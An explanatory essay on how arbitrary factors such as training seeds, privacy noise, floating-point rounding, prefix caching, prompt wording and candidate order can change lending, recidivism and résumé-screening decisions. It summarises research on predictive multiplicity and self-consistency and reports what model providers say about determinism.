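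Kroll and colleagues apply their method to the US diversity visa lottery, through which the State Department grants 50,000 visas a year. The department's software took random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat a draw, and programming errors led the department to announce incorrect results in the 2012 lottery. Publishing the entries would violate applicants' privacy. Under the redesign, the department would instead publish cryptographic commitments to its software and to the entries, and would generate the seed at a public ceremony or together with outside organisations. It would then supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The proof would show that the committed software, applied to the committed entries, produces the announced winners. A lender could use the same method without publishing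 anyone's finances. However, Kroll and colleagues admit that proving there are no fake entries is technically difficult.

A lender could also commit to its data and code, draw the training seed in public, and train the model once. This would stop developers from trying seeds until they liked the results. But the seed would still have helped decide each later applicant's result before she applied, and she would get the same result from any other lender using the same model. How many people this affects depends on how often equally accurate models disagree, which researchers have measured by training the same model many times.

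## Experiments that retrain the same model many times

To find out whether a refusal depended on the training seed, a researcher can retrain the model with a different seed and see whether the decision changes. In a typical experiment, the researcher keeps the task and training method the same and changes one thing, such as the seed, the sample of past records, or another choice that a competent developer could have made differently. The researcher trains dozens or thousands of models, runs them all on the same people, and counts the people whose predictions differ between models.

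The count depends on what the researcher changes. Changing only the seed measures the effect of randomness in the training program, while changing the sample simulates a lender with different past customers. Instead of retraining at random, a researcher can also search for the accurate models whose decisions differ most from those of the one in use, which gives a worst case.

### Ambiguity and discrepancy

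Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, took the worst-case approach. They first find the most accurate model of a given type, h₀, and then consider the set S of all models of that type whose error rate is at most ε higher. For n people, they define two measures:

ambiguity = (1/n) Σ_i max_{h ∈ S} 1[h(x_i) ≠ h₀(x_i)]

discrepancy = max_{h ∈ S} (1/n) Σ_i 1[h(x_i) ≠ h₀(x_i)]

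The term 1[...] equals 1 if h and h₀ give person x_i different predictions, and 0 otherwise. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one model in S disagrees with the best model. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if the developer replaced the best model with one other model from S. Ambiguity is always at least as large as discrepancy because it counts everyone whose prediction would change under any model in S, not just under one model.

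Their small worked example can be restated as a lending problem. Suppose that 100 borrowers fall into four groups of 25, according to two yes-or-no facts about them, and that the borrowers who repay are those for whom exactly one of the facts is true. A model that gives points for each fact and compares the total with a threshold can't reproduce this pattern. At best it gets three of the four groups right, which makes it 75% accurate. Four different models achieve this, each wrong about a different group. Any two of them disagree about 50 borrowers, so the discrepancy is 50%. For every borrower, at least one model approves the loan and at least one refuses it, so the ambiguity is 100%.

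Accuracy limits how much models can disagree. When two models give opposite yes-or-no predictions about someone, one of them must be wrong, so the disagreements cannot outnumber the two models' errors added together. If R is the error rate of the best model, it follows that

discrepancy ≤ 2R + ε

In the example, R is 25% and ε is zero, so the discrepancy is as high as it can be. A credit model that is wrong about 5% of borrowers can have a discrepancy of at most 11% when ε is one percentage point.

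The main test used records that the news organisation ProPublica had published about people scored by COMPAS, a US tool for predicting reoffending. The task was to predict whether someone would be rearrested, and the best linear model was wrong about a third of the time. Marx and colleagues found another model, only one percentage point less accurate, that changed about 17% of the predictions. For 44% of people, at least one model within that margin reversed the prediction. Across eight datasets from the US criminal justice system, the share of people whose predictions could be reversed within the same margin ranged from 4% to 53%. For predictions of violent offences, the share was 72.9% among African Americans and 37.2% among white people.

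These figures describe which models exist, and an ordinary developer might never come across the most extreme ones. Marx and colleagues also fitted 1,100 models in a conventional way, varying only how strongly the training method penalised large weights. On the COMPAS data, this produced an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7%, which is closer to what a developer would see after routine refitting. The higher figures describe how many people could get another answer from an equally defensible model. The paper uses lending only as an illustration, so it gives no comparable figures for credit.

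### Self-consistency

Ambiguity counts a person the same way whether one competing model disagrees or half of them do. To separate these cases, Cooper, Lee and colleagues, in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2024), measured how evenly the models split. They trained 100 models on different samples of the COMPAS records. All 100 gave the same prediction for one person, but for another, 50 predicted reoffending and 50 did not, so that person's prediction depended entirely on which model was used. The researchers had deliberately searched for these two extremes.

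Each sample was a bootstrap sample, meaning the program drew records at random from the original data and put each one back before the next draw. Some records appear several times and roughly a third do not appear at all. The method imitates collecting the data again, although all the records come from the same original set.

Self-consistency is the probability that two models from the same training process agree about a given person. If B₀ of the B models answer no and B₁ answer yes, the estimate is

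self-consistency = 1 − 2·B₀·B₁ / (B(B − 1))

The denominator is the number of ordered pairs of different models, and 2·B₀·B₁ of those pairs disagree. With 100 models and a 50/50 split, the result is 1 − 5,000/9,900, or 0.49. An 80/20 split gives 1 − 3,200/9,900, or 0.68. Full agreement gives 1. The lowest possible value is about one half, because when the models split evenly, two randomly chosen models still agree about half the time.

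Cooper and colleagues then trained 101 random forests on each of ten splits of the COMPAS data. About half of the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, meaning that fewer than about 82 in 100 models gave the majority answer. Nearly a quarter scored close to 0.5. On an older dataset used to predict people's incomes, most people scored above 0.9, but the models disagreed more about men than about women.

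The full-length version, *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023), also covers two public credit datasets, one German and one Taiwanese. It sets a cut-off of 0.75, which requires roughly 86 or more models in 100 to agree. The table gives the share of people below this cut-off. Logistic regression adds up weighted facts about a person and turns the total into a probability, while a decision tree classifies the person through a series of questions.

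| Data and type of model | Average error (women / men) | Below 0.75 self-consistency (women / men) |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, logistic regression | 17.8% / 20.9% | 2.1% / 2.5% |
| Taiwan, random forest | 20.5% / 23.3% | 24.0% / 28.1% |
| Taiwan, single decision tree | 26.8% / 29.1% | 56.7% / 59.9% |
| Germany, logistic regression | 23.3% / 24.2% | 20.8% / 21.2% |
| Germany, single decision tree | 33.0% / 31.9% | 65.2% / 65.2% |

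On the Taiwanese data, a random forest made only about three percentage points more errors than logistic regression, but it left over ten times as many people below the cut-off. A lender that compared the two on accuracy alone would see little difference, but with the random forest, about a quarter of its customers would get answers that depended heavily on the training sample. More data does not necessarily solve this. Even with over 244,000 New York mortgage applications, random forests left a large share of people below the cut-off.

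A prediction can have high self-consistency and still be wrong. In Creel and Hellman's Williams College example, the models from every seed might agree in wrongly rejecting the college's later graduates. When models disagree, retraining cannot identify the correct prediction. It can show that the borrower at 58% would have been approved under another seed, but only her repayments could show which model was right, and a lender that refuses her will never see them.

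Disagreement between the models is still a useful warning of error. On the income data, Cooper and colleagues found an error rate close to 40% among people below the cut-off, compared with 17% for the average model on everyone. A system could therefore withhold an automatic answer from these people, which is the idea behind Cooper and colleagues' proposed remedy.

### Variance in group comparisons

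Researchers often judge a model's fairness by comparing its error rates across groups. A false positive is a person the model wrongly labels as positive, such as someone it predicts will reoffend but who does not. A false negative is the opposite error. A difference in these rates between two groups may recur each time a model is trained with the same data and method, or it may be specific to the one model the researcher happened to train.

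Cooper and colleagues found that models trained in the same way could have very different error rates for the same group. For logistic regression on the COMPAS data, the average gap in false positive rates between non-white and white people was 2.1 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points across models. One model could show almost no gap while another showed a gap of about four points. Most earlier studies had tested only a few models with a handful of seeds, so chance may account for some of the unfairness they reported and some of the improvement they credited to a remedy.

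After allowing for this variation, Cooper and colleagues concluded in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* that most standard datasets are close to fair. This stronger conclusion needs correcting because the paper's tables give false positives and false negatives as shares of each whole group. For non-white people in the COMPAS data, for example, the two figures, 14.7% and 18.3%, add up to the group's total error of 33.0%. The usual false positive rate is a share of only the people who were not rearrested. Recalculated that way from the same tables, the rate is about 29% for non-white people and 21% for white people, a gap of eight points instead of two. Averaging over many models removes the part of a gap that is due to chance, but on the usual measure a substantial gap remains.

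### What makes models disagree more

Ganesh, Strobel and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, compared the sources of randomness in training neural networks and found that the order in which the training program reads the records accounted for most of the variation in group fairness. The variation stemmed from under-represented groups, for whom the model's predictions were especially unstable during training. The researchers could change a group's accuracy by altering the order for a single epoch, meaning one pass through the data, with almost no effect on the model's overall performance. The seed usually sets this order, so the choice of seed can help or harm a small group without any visible change in overall accuracy.

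Some lenders may add randomness deliberately to protect the people in their records. Differential privacy is a formal guarantee that adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any training result only slightly. A parameter ε, unrelated to the error margin ε above, limits the change, and a lower value means more privacy. Developers usually achieve this guarantee by adding random noise during training or to the finished weights.

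Kulynych, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training*, studied what this noise does to individual predictions. They kept the data fixed and changed only the random seed, so their results bear more directly on seeds than those of Cooper and colleagues. For one simple method, which adds noise to the weights of a finished logistic regression, they derive the share p of noisy models that give a person a positive answer:

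p = Φ(s / σ)

Here s is the person's score in the original model, measured from the threshold and scaled by the size of her data, σ is the amount of noise, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a borrower's s is half of σ, p is 69%. Halving ε doubles the noise in this method, which lowers p to 60%. Without the noise, this data and method would always produce the same model, and the borrower would be approved every time.

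They also trained 5,000 models at each of several privacy levels on real datasets, and measured disagreement on a scale where 0 means all models agree and 1 means the prediction is equivalent to a coin flip. On records of breast tumours, average disagreement rose from 0.25 at the weakest privacy level to 0.62 at the strongest. One 56-year-old patient had a malignant tumour, but 42% of the models at the strongest level classified it as benign. On a set of 653 credit card applications, disagreement was above 0.9 at every privacy level. But the credit models were poor, and at the strongest level they could barely tell good applications from bad ones, so this result is weak evidence about a credit model that a lender would use.

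Kulynych and colleagues found that disagreement can come directly from the noise used in private training, not just from lower accuracy. On artificial data, disagreement among private models reached 0.8 for some people, even though the models' accuracy was within one percentage point of the best possible. Improving the accuracy of private training would therefore not always make its decisions less arbitrary.

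They also reject the argument that this disagreement is fair in the way a lottery is, because private training draws its noise only once, before the model decides any case. A lender could not publish the seed to reassure applicants, because anyone who recreated the noise might be able to remove it and learn about the people in the training records.

*Individual Arbitrariness and Group Fairness*, a 2023 paper by Long and colleagues, showed that training methods aimed only at accuracy and group fairness can also make retrained models disagree more about individuals. There are usually many ways to equalise the approval rates of two groups, and each changes the result for different people. A lender could therefore report good figures for accuracy and group fairness while many of its individual decisions depended on which of these solutions training happened to reach.

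### Choosing a seed for its fairness score

In *One Model Many Scores* (2024), Simson, Pfisterer and Kern studied a model that predicts who has public health insurance. They listed choices that developers often make without much thought, both in building a model and in testing it, and calculated the results for every combination. The same model could get very different fairness scores depending on how they evaluated it. A developer who wanted to present a discriminatory model as fair could search these combinations and report only the most flattering one.

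Developers can search over seeds in the same way, and doing so leaves less evidence because nobody expects them to justify a seed. Suppose one seed in ten gives a model whose measured gap between two groups is below a regulator's limit. A developer who tries 20 seeds has an 88% chance of finding at least one such model. The developer can then fix that seed, and anyone who reruns the training will measure the same gap. That gap may be small partly because of which people happened to be in the test data, in which case it will be larger among real applicants.

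Trying many seeds can be legitimate. If several models are equally accurate and one really does treat groups more equally, a lender has a good reason to use it. Marx and colleagues support using a second goal to choose between competing models, provided that goal is genuine. The developer should then measure the gap between groups again, on people whose data were not used to choose the model, and report how many seeds were tried. Drawing the seed in public and training once, as described earlier, would prevent both dishonest searches and legitimate ones like this.

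Even a good-faith search for a fairer model can fail to settle individual decisions. Using the COMPAS data, Marx and colleagues searched the models within one percentage point of the best for those with the smallest difference in accuracy between African Americans and other groups. They found 102 models within one percentage point of that smallest difference.

### Evidence that similar models often agree

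Most of these experiments date from before 2025 and use a few public datasets. More recent work on a system in actual use found much less disagreement. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to help staff judge the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. They assembled data on 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, then searched for simple scoring models that were about equally accurate, had similarly small differences in error rates between groups, and never raised a prisoner's score because of progress in rehabilitation.

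Ten searches with different seeds produced 78 models within one percentage point of the best error rate found. Among 1,881 people released in 2019, pairs of models agreed on 91% of cases on average, and all 78 models agreed on nearly 70%. They agreed this often even though they gave quite different weights to the same facts. Most of the disagreement was about people close to the threshold.

To judge how high 91% is, Singh and Castillo prove a lower bound on average agreement. Let K be the number of models, L their average error rate, μ = K·L the average number of models that are wrong about a person, and δ the fractional part of μ. Then

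average self-consistency ≥ 1 − [μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] / (K(K − 1)/2)

Two models disagree about a person exactly when one is wrong and the other is right. If r of K models are wrong about someone, r(K − r) pairs disagree about that person. The average number of disagreeing pairs is greatest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible across people. With 78 models that are each wrong 35% of the time, roughly the error rate of individual models in this study, average agreement between pairs must therefore be at least about 54%. The observed 91% is far higher because the models tended to be wrong about the same people.

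This is good evidence that many accurate models can exist without producing many arbitrary decisions. It also supports restricting a model to rules that make sense for the task, which Singh and Castillo suggest may have contributed to the agreement. But the remaining 30% of people got at least one prediction of each kind, so ambiguity among these 78 models was about 30%, well within the range that Marx and colleagues reported. The two studies also searched for models differently. Singh and Castillo counted disagreements among the models their searches returned, and they leave open whether another acceptable model could change a given person's prediction. Part of the 91% is also agreement on wrong answers, because models that make the same mistakes agree with each other.

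To handle the disagreement, they then tested a simple policy that gives each person the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models assigns. A person counts as likely to reoffend only if every model predicts it. The table compares this policy with the system in use and with individual new models on the people released in 2019.

| | Accuracy | Non-reoffenders labelled as likely to reoffend | Reoffenders missed |
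|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi as used | 71.5% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
| One new model (average of ten) | 64.6% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| Lowest score from 78 models | 71.2% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

Compared with a single new model, the policy wrongly labels far fewer people as reoffenders but misses nearly twice as many who do reoffend. Singh and Castillo compared it with combining the models, picking one at random for each person, and using the highest score. It had the best balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to reoffenders and non-reoffenders. They argue for it partly on legal grounds. Criminal law favours the defendant when there is doubt, and a prisoner can hardly contest a score by finding another model that would have given a lower one, which the policy in effect does for them.

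Some of the policy's success probably comes from the training data. For the most recent years, Singh and Castillo could include people who had already reoffended, but could not yet confirm that anyone else had stayed out of prison for five years. As a result, about 55% of people in the training data were reoffenders, compared with 29% of those released in 2019. Models trained on this data will tend to overestimate risk, and taking the lowest score partly corrects this. Singh and Castillo acknowledge the effect but point out that any up-to-date training set would have the same gap. The policy's results also depend on how many models the developer collects, because adding a model can lower a person's score but never raise it.

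A lender could copy this policy by approving anyone whom at least one of its equally accurate models would approve. The borrower at 58% would then get her loan if another seed put her at 62%, although the lender would have to accept more defaults. An employer with one vacancy could not do the same, because different models might rank different applicants first. It would still have to choose among them, perhaps with one of the lotteries described earlier.

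Applicants cannot run any of these experiments, because retraining requires the lender's records and code. Even an employer may be unable to retrain a large language model that it rents from another company, but the employer can submit the same résumé twice and see whether the answer changes.

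## Experiments that repeat a run with nothing changed

Researchers have repeated training runs with the same seed, and sent language models the same request at zero temperature, without changing anything between runs. The results often differ, because a seed fixes the random numbers a program uses but not the order in which the computer does its arithmetic.

### Training again with the same seed

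In *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?* (2021), Qian, Pham and colleagues repeatedly trained neural networks to classify images, keeping the seed, data, settings, software and hardware the same. Every run began from the same weights and read the images in the same order. They tested 27 training methods, including 22 designed to reduce bias. They ran each method 16 times and scored the resulting 432 models on seven measures of bias.

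In the most extreme case, one measure of gender bias ranged from 27.3% to 39.9% across 16 runs of a single method. For another method, the same measure varied by less than 0.1 percentage points, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the task. Even a small change can matter near a legal limit. Two runs of one system scored 17.9% and 20.4% on a measure of disparate impact (unequal results between groups), on opposite sides of a 20% threshold from a US legal case.

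A single run can also make a method for reducing bias look better than it is. One such method scored 6.1% in one run, against 7.8% for ordinary training (lower is better). Over 16 runs it averaged 8.7%, worse than the 7.4% average for ordinary training. Of the 32 papers on fairness in deep learning that Qian and colleagues surveyed, only 11 used several identical runs.

A developer looking for a flattering fairness score therefore doesn't need to try many seeds, since rerunning the program with one seed can also change the score. This also makes drawing the seed in public a weaker safeguard, because an auditor who repeats the lender's training and gets a different model cannot tell whether the lender cheated. Software that repeated training exactly would solve this, but in 2021 the deterministic modes of the main libraries did not remove the variation. Qian and colleagues studied only images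 and reported bias scores, not changes in individual predictions, so their figures do not show how many borrowers would get a different answer.

### How rounding can reverse an answer

A trained language model has fixed weights, and greedy decoding involves no random draw, but the model's answers can still vary because computers round, which can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. The exact answer is 1,008. Real computers keep more digits, so the differences are smaller, but a language model computes a huge number of long sums for every token.

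Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why the order of these sums changes. A server usually processes several people's requests in a batch to make better use of the chip. With a large batch, each of the chip's cores can do whole sums by itself. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and adds up the partial results at the end. The same numbers are then added in a different order, so the logits can differ slightly.

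Thinking Machines Lab argues that a server running a language model gives exactly the same results when it receives exactly the same set of requests. It therefore rejects what had been a common explanation, that results vary because the cores finish in an unpredictable order. But an employer who rents a model does not control who else is using the server, so an applicant's result can depend on how busy the server was when her résumé arrived.

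These differences matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In the earlier example, "reject" has a logit of 2.04 and "advance" has 2.00, a gap of 0.04. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) measured how much batching changes the gap between the two highest logits. In a small model that used bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, about half of the gaps did not change. The smallest change among the rest was 0.0625, which is larger than the applicant's gap. If a change of that size favors "advance", greedy decoding picks "advance" instead of "reject". Of 32,640 token predictions, 320 (about 1%) flipped when the model processed the text in a batch of 32 instead of alone. No predictions flipped with a 32-bit format.

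A flipped token can then change the rest of the text. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and further differences followed. Both phrases are true, so a flip need not change the substance of an answer. But *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small rounding differences early in a reasoning model's output can lead to a different chain of reasoning and affect accuracy. A hiring model that writes a page of reasoning before it outputs "reject" has many more tokens that could flip than one that answers in a single word.

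### How often answers change, and for whom

In an early study, *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) gave five models eight sets of multiple-choice questions ten times each, with a fixed seed and the temperature at zero. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs. GPT-4o chose the same answer in all ten runs for 99.6% of questions about whether a route returns to its starting point, but for only 50% of college mathematics questions. Longer outputs tended to be less consistent. One of the smaller models gave deterministic results when the researchers ran it on their own computers without the usual techniques for speeding it up.

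These models are old, and some of the disagreement between runs may come from the program that extracted the answers, which Atil and colleagues admit was rather rigid. Exam questions also differ from job applications. Still, consistency varied between tasks, so a hiring system that gives the same results every time an employer tests it on a few easy résumés may not do so on harder ones.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, looked at the probabilities behind the text. They ran each test question 50 times on models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, in batches with other randomly chosen questions. The logits varied by similar amounts whatever the token's probability. The probabilities themselves barely moved when they were close to 0 or 1, and moved most between about 0.2 and 0.8. With only two possible tokens, calculus gives the reason:

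Δp ≈ p(1 − p) · Δz

Here p is the probability of one token, Δz is a small change in the gap between the two logits, and Δp is the resulting change in p. If Δz is 0.1, a 51% chance of rejection changes by about 2.5 percentage points, which is enough to reverse a greedy decision. A 99% chance changes by only 0.1 points.

Under greedy decoding, the applicants at risk are therefore those whose chance of rejection is near 50%. If an employer instead samples at temperature 1 with a fixed seed that gives u = 0.37, the applicants at risk are those near 37%, since rounding can push them across that hidden threshold.

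### When earlier requests affect the answer

Hiring systems often send the same instructions and job description before every résumé. To save time, a server can store its intermediate results for this shared opening and reuse them for the next applicant. This technique, called prefix caching, should not affect the answer, but it changes how the server groups its calculations and therefore how it rounds.

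*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolated the effect of caching by sending requests one at a time, so that batching with other people's requests could not affect the output. It tested ten combinations of model, number format and serving program on 80 multi-step tasks that involved operating software tools, with greedy decoding and a fixed seed. With caching off, every repeat was identical, down to the probability of each token. Turning caching on changed the output in 36% to 91% of the tasks, depending on the combination. Repeating a run with caching on changed the output in 9% to 78% of them, because the server still held results from earlier requests.

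These percentages count any difference in the output, however trivial. They were higher for models with compressed weights, which many people use to save memory. In one model with 7 billion parameters, caching changed the output in 37% of tasks at 16 bits per weight and 83% at about four bits. Near-ties were hardly more common in the compressed models, but caching changed the logits of those models much more.

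For the four-bit version, the researchers also recorded the gap between the top two tokens when a flip occurred. The middle column below converts each gap into the leading token's probability, assuming that only those two tokens have any real chance.

| Gap between the top two logits | Probability of the leading token | Tokens that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 50–52% | 19 of 42 (45%) |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 52–57% | 22 of 90 (24%) |
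| 0.3 to 1 | 57–73% | 20 of 246 (8%) |
| 1 to 3 | 73–95% | 4 of 629 (0.6%) |
| Above 3 | Over 95% | 0 of 8,038 |

If a résumé screen behaved like this, turning on caching would reverse nearly half of the closest decisions and none of the clear ones. It would not necessarily make the screen less accurate. On 500 school mathematics problems, caching changed the text of 45% of the answers, but only 12 switched between right and wrong. Nine were right only with caching and three only without it, a difference small enough to be chance.

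### What exact repeatability costs

Thinking Machines Lab made the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance. With this change, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. In a speed test, a smaller model took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short texts with standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two batch-invariant versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, built on this work to offer a deterministic mode.

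There are other ways to get repeatable results. Using 32-bit numbers roughly doubles the memory and computation. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty mention methods that recompute only the risky tokens, between 8% and 19% of the total in the models they cite. An employer could also turn off caching and process one résumé at a time, but would lose most of the savings from caching and batching. The extra memory and computation matter to a company serving millions of users, but seem manageable for an employer that runs its own model, since an extra 16 seconds per 1,000 short answers is very little compared with the time a recruiter spends on one interview.

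Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to avoid the running cost by training the model to have fewer near-ties. They added a penalty to the usual training loss:

L = L_CE + λ · max(0, m − (z₁ − z₂))

L_CE is the usual loss, which rewards the model for predicting the right token, z₁ and z₂ are the two highest logits, m is the desired margin between them, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero if the gap is at least m. The margin m is set at twice the size of a near-worst-case rounding disturbance, because rounding might lower the leading logit by the size of that disturbance and raise the other by just as much.

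In a model with half a billion parameters, this training reduced flips by 35% on mathematics problems. The share of answers that changed when the model ran in a batch fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, so the training still did not guarantee a repeatable answer. Accuracy also fell, by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points depending on the margin. The remaining flips happened at the same typical gap as before, and the benefit did not carry over to programming problems.

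The method also makes decisions more consistent without giving better reasons for them. The penalty widens the gap between the top two tokens, whichever of them is correct. In a hiring model, it might turn a 51% chance of rejection into 70% without new evidence about the applicant. A recruiter who treated that probability as a measure of confidence would have less reason to check the case.

Batch invariance doesn't change the gap between "reject" and "advance", but it does ensure that the applicant at 51% gets "reject" every time. Engineers must also choose the fixed order of addition. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's examples, the software splits a long sum into pieces of 256 numbers. Another size would be just as valid mathematically and might have put "advance" slightly ahead. Her result would then depend on a choice that nobody made with hiring in mind, much as it can depend on a training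 seed.

Exact repeatability is still useful for audits, and rounding errors are a poor substitute for a lottery. They give some borderline applicants a second chance, but nobody sets the odds, which can be as lopsided as the 992 to 8 split in the Feynman texts. An employer who thinks near-ties deserve a lottery should make the system deterministic, identify the near-ties, and hold a proper draw.

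### What providers promise

Employers that rent a model usually cannot change how the server adds numbers. Hydari and Iqbal note that a seed generally cannot remove the resulting variation from a managed service, and most providers' documentation is consistent with that. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes outputs as non-deterministic by default and says the seed offers "some control". Microsoft warns that determinism "isn't guaranteed" even if the seed and the system fingerprint (a code that identifies the provider's current configuration) both match, and that longer outputs tend to vary more. Anthropic's developer documentation says results "will not be fully deterministic" even at a temperature of 0.0.

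Cohere makes a stronger promise. Cohere's *Temperature* says a temperature of 0 "will always yield the same output", and its documentation on seeds says the same seed will produce the same tokens. But Cohere adds that model updates may invalidate a seed, so a refusal from last spring might not be reproducible today.

OpenAI may also be phasing out seeds. Its *Create chat completion* recommends a newer interface, Responses, for new projects. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that Responses has no seed setting and that the older interface marks its seed setting as deprecated, though this is not an official statement. Either way, an employer that relies on a rented model should save each output when the system produces it, because the employer may not be able to generate the same one again.

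### What repeated runs can and cannot show

If the same résumé gets "advance" in one run and "reject" in another, the employer knows that something irrelevant decided the result. Repeating a run requires no access to the model's weights or training data. But a few repeats can easily miss a rare flip. If the less common answer appears in 8 of every 1,000 runs, ten repeats will miss it about 92% of the time, and 300 repeats will still miss it about 9% of the time.

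Looking at the token probabilities may be quicker than repeating the run. Fu and colleagues suggest that a single run could be enough to estimate the risk, since a token with a probability near 50% is fragile whether or not it happens to flip. This would work well for a model that answers in one word, provided the employer can see the probabilities. It is less reliable for a model that reasons first. Such a model might argue against the applicant and then give "reject" a probability of 99%, when one different token near the start would have led it to argue for her and give "advance" 99%. The final probability would not show the near-tie earlier in the reasoning.

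The conditions of the test matter too. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batch size did not affect one model's logits when the text was 512 tokens long, but at 384 tokens more than half of the gaps changed in batches of 8 or 16. An employer that tested this model only on 512-token résumés could wrongly conclude that it was deterministic. Repeats in quick succession can also mislead if the server is in the same state each time. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, the four-bit model gave identical answers to 100 mathematics problems each time it ran with caching, and identical answers each time it ran without caching, but the wording differed between the two settings on 43 of the problems.

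A model that gave the same decision under every server condition could still be wrong. Repeating a run also cannot show how the model would respond to a trivial change in the application, such as a reworded sentence or a different position in a pile of résumés.

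## Experiments that reword or reorder the same application

After a refusal, an applicant may reword her résumé and apply again. If the facts are the same, the decision should be too. Researchers test this by keeping the model and the facts fixed while changing the wording, the layout, the order of the candidates or the format of the prompt. The share of decisions that change is the flip rate. A fixed seed and temperature zero do not prevent these changes, because each version is a different input, and a deterministic system can consistently refuse one version of a résumé and accept another.

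These experiments are harder to interpret than repeated runs. A rewrite may accidentally drop or add a fact, and then the decision ought to change. Presentation can also be relevant, since a badly written letter is evidence about an applicant for an editing job. Some decisions would have changed without the rewrite, because answers can vary even when the text is identical. The best studies check for all three problems, but several check for only some of them.

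### Prompt multiplicity

The prompt for a résumé screen includes the employer's instructions and the résumé, and a developer could have phrased those instructions in many ways. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) adapts predictive multiplicity to this choice of wording. A model shows prompt multiplicity on a set of questions if two reasonable prompts lead it to different answers on at least one of them. In this version, ambiguity is the share of questions on which at least two of the prompts produce different answers, and self-consistency is the chance that two randomly chosen prompts get the same answer from one model.

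Researchers tested 16 models on multiple-choice questions. Each model's answer was the option whose text it assigned the highest probability, so the method involved no random draw. On a set of medical questions, GPT-NeoX-20B's accuracy was about 29% and varied by only 0.4 percentage points between prompts, yet its answer changed on 52% of the questions. As with retrained models, the changes in individual answers were not visible in the accuracy figures.

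Ganesh and colleagues distinguish mistakes that a model makes inconsistently from mistakes that it repeats. When they shuffled the answer options for a question about treating a pregnant woman, Llama3-8B chose different answers. Llama3-8B-Instruct chose tetracycline every time, although the drug has known risks in pregnancy. Repeated testing would expose the first model's unreliability but not the second's. The researchers also treat a correct answer as random if it depends on how the prompt is written. In hiring, this means that an applicant who advances only under one phrasing of the employer's instructions is as subject to chance as an applicant whom that phrasing rejects.

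These results come from quiz questions that the models mostly got wrong, so they provide little evidence about how often a résumé screen's decision would change.

### The order of the candidates

In *Can AI Judge You?*, a study of résumé screening, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) generated a résumé with exactly the required qualifications for each of 14 jobs in India, including backend engineer and orthopaedic surgeon. They made 14 variants of each résumé by removing up to three required qualifications or adding up to three preferred ones, for a total of 210 résumés. Since each variant differs from its original only in these qualifications, the researchers know which of the two is stronger. Fifteen experts reviewed a sample of the pairs and agreed with the intended order in about 80% of their judgements. Four open-weight models then assessed each résumé 20 times at temperature zero.

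When the models compared two résumés, all four picked the stronger one significantly more often if it came second. The difference was 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Both picked the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. Roy and colleagues conclude that the weaker candidate was then more likely to win, but the models could also declare a tie, which may explain some of these failures. Roy and colleagues also gave the models lists of four résumés in all 24 orders. The strongest candidate was the most likely to win, but her chances were highest when she was listed last and fell as she moved up the list.

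Other models favour the first candidate. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) had 22 models choose between pairs of CVs. They picked the first candidate 63.5% of the time, according to Rozado's post on the results. The preference was statistically significant in 21 of the models. If every pair appears in both orders, a first-place share of 63.5% means that reversing the order changes the winner in at least 27% of pairs (63.5 minus 36.5). *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) found that models can favour the first option when all the candidates are strong and later options when they are weaker, so an employer cannot correct for order with a single fixed adjustment.

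More recent large models seem much less sensitive. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at temperature zero. When a request listed one application four times under different names, the models returned a tie every time. When the four candidates differed in quality, being listed first raised a candidate's rank by an average of 0.11 places, or one place in about every nine rankings.

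This experiment allowed ties, unlike many real screening systems. Vohra and Ravikiran chose not to test a version without ties, because a model forced to rank identical applications must choose arbitrarily, and only their position can systematically influence the choice. An employer that needs a strict ranking may therefore see larger order effects than they did. If it always lists applicants by surname or time of arrival, its results will be repeatable, but the same people will benefit every time.

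### Two equally qualified candidates

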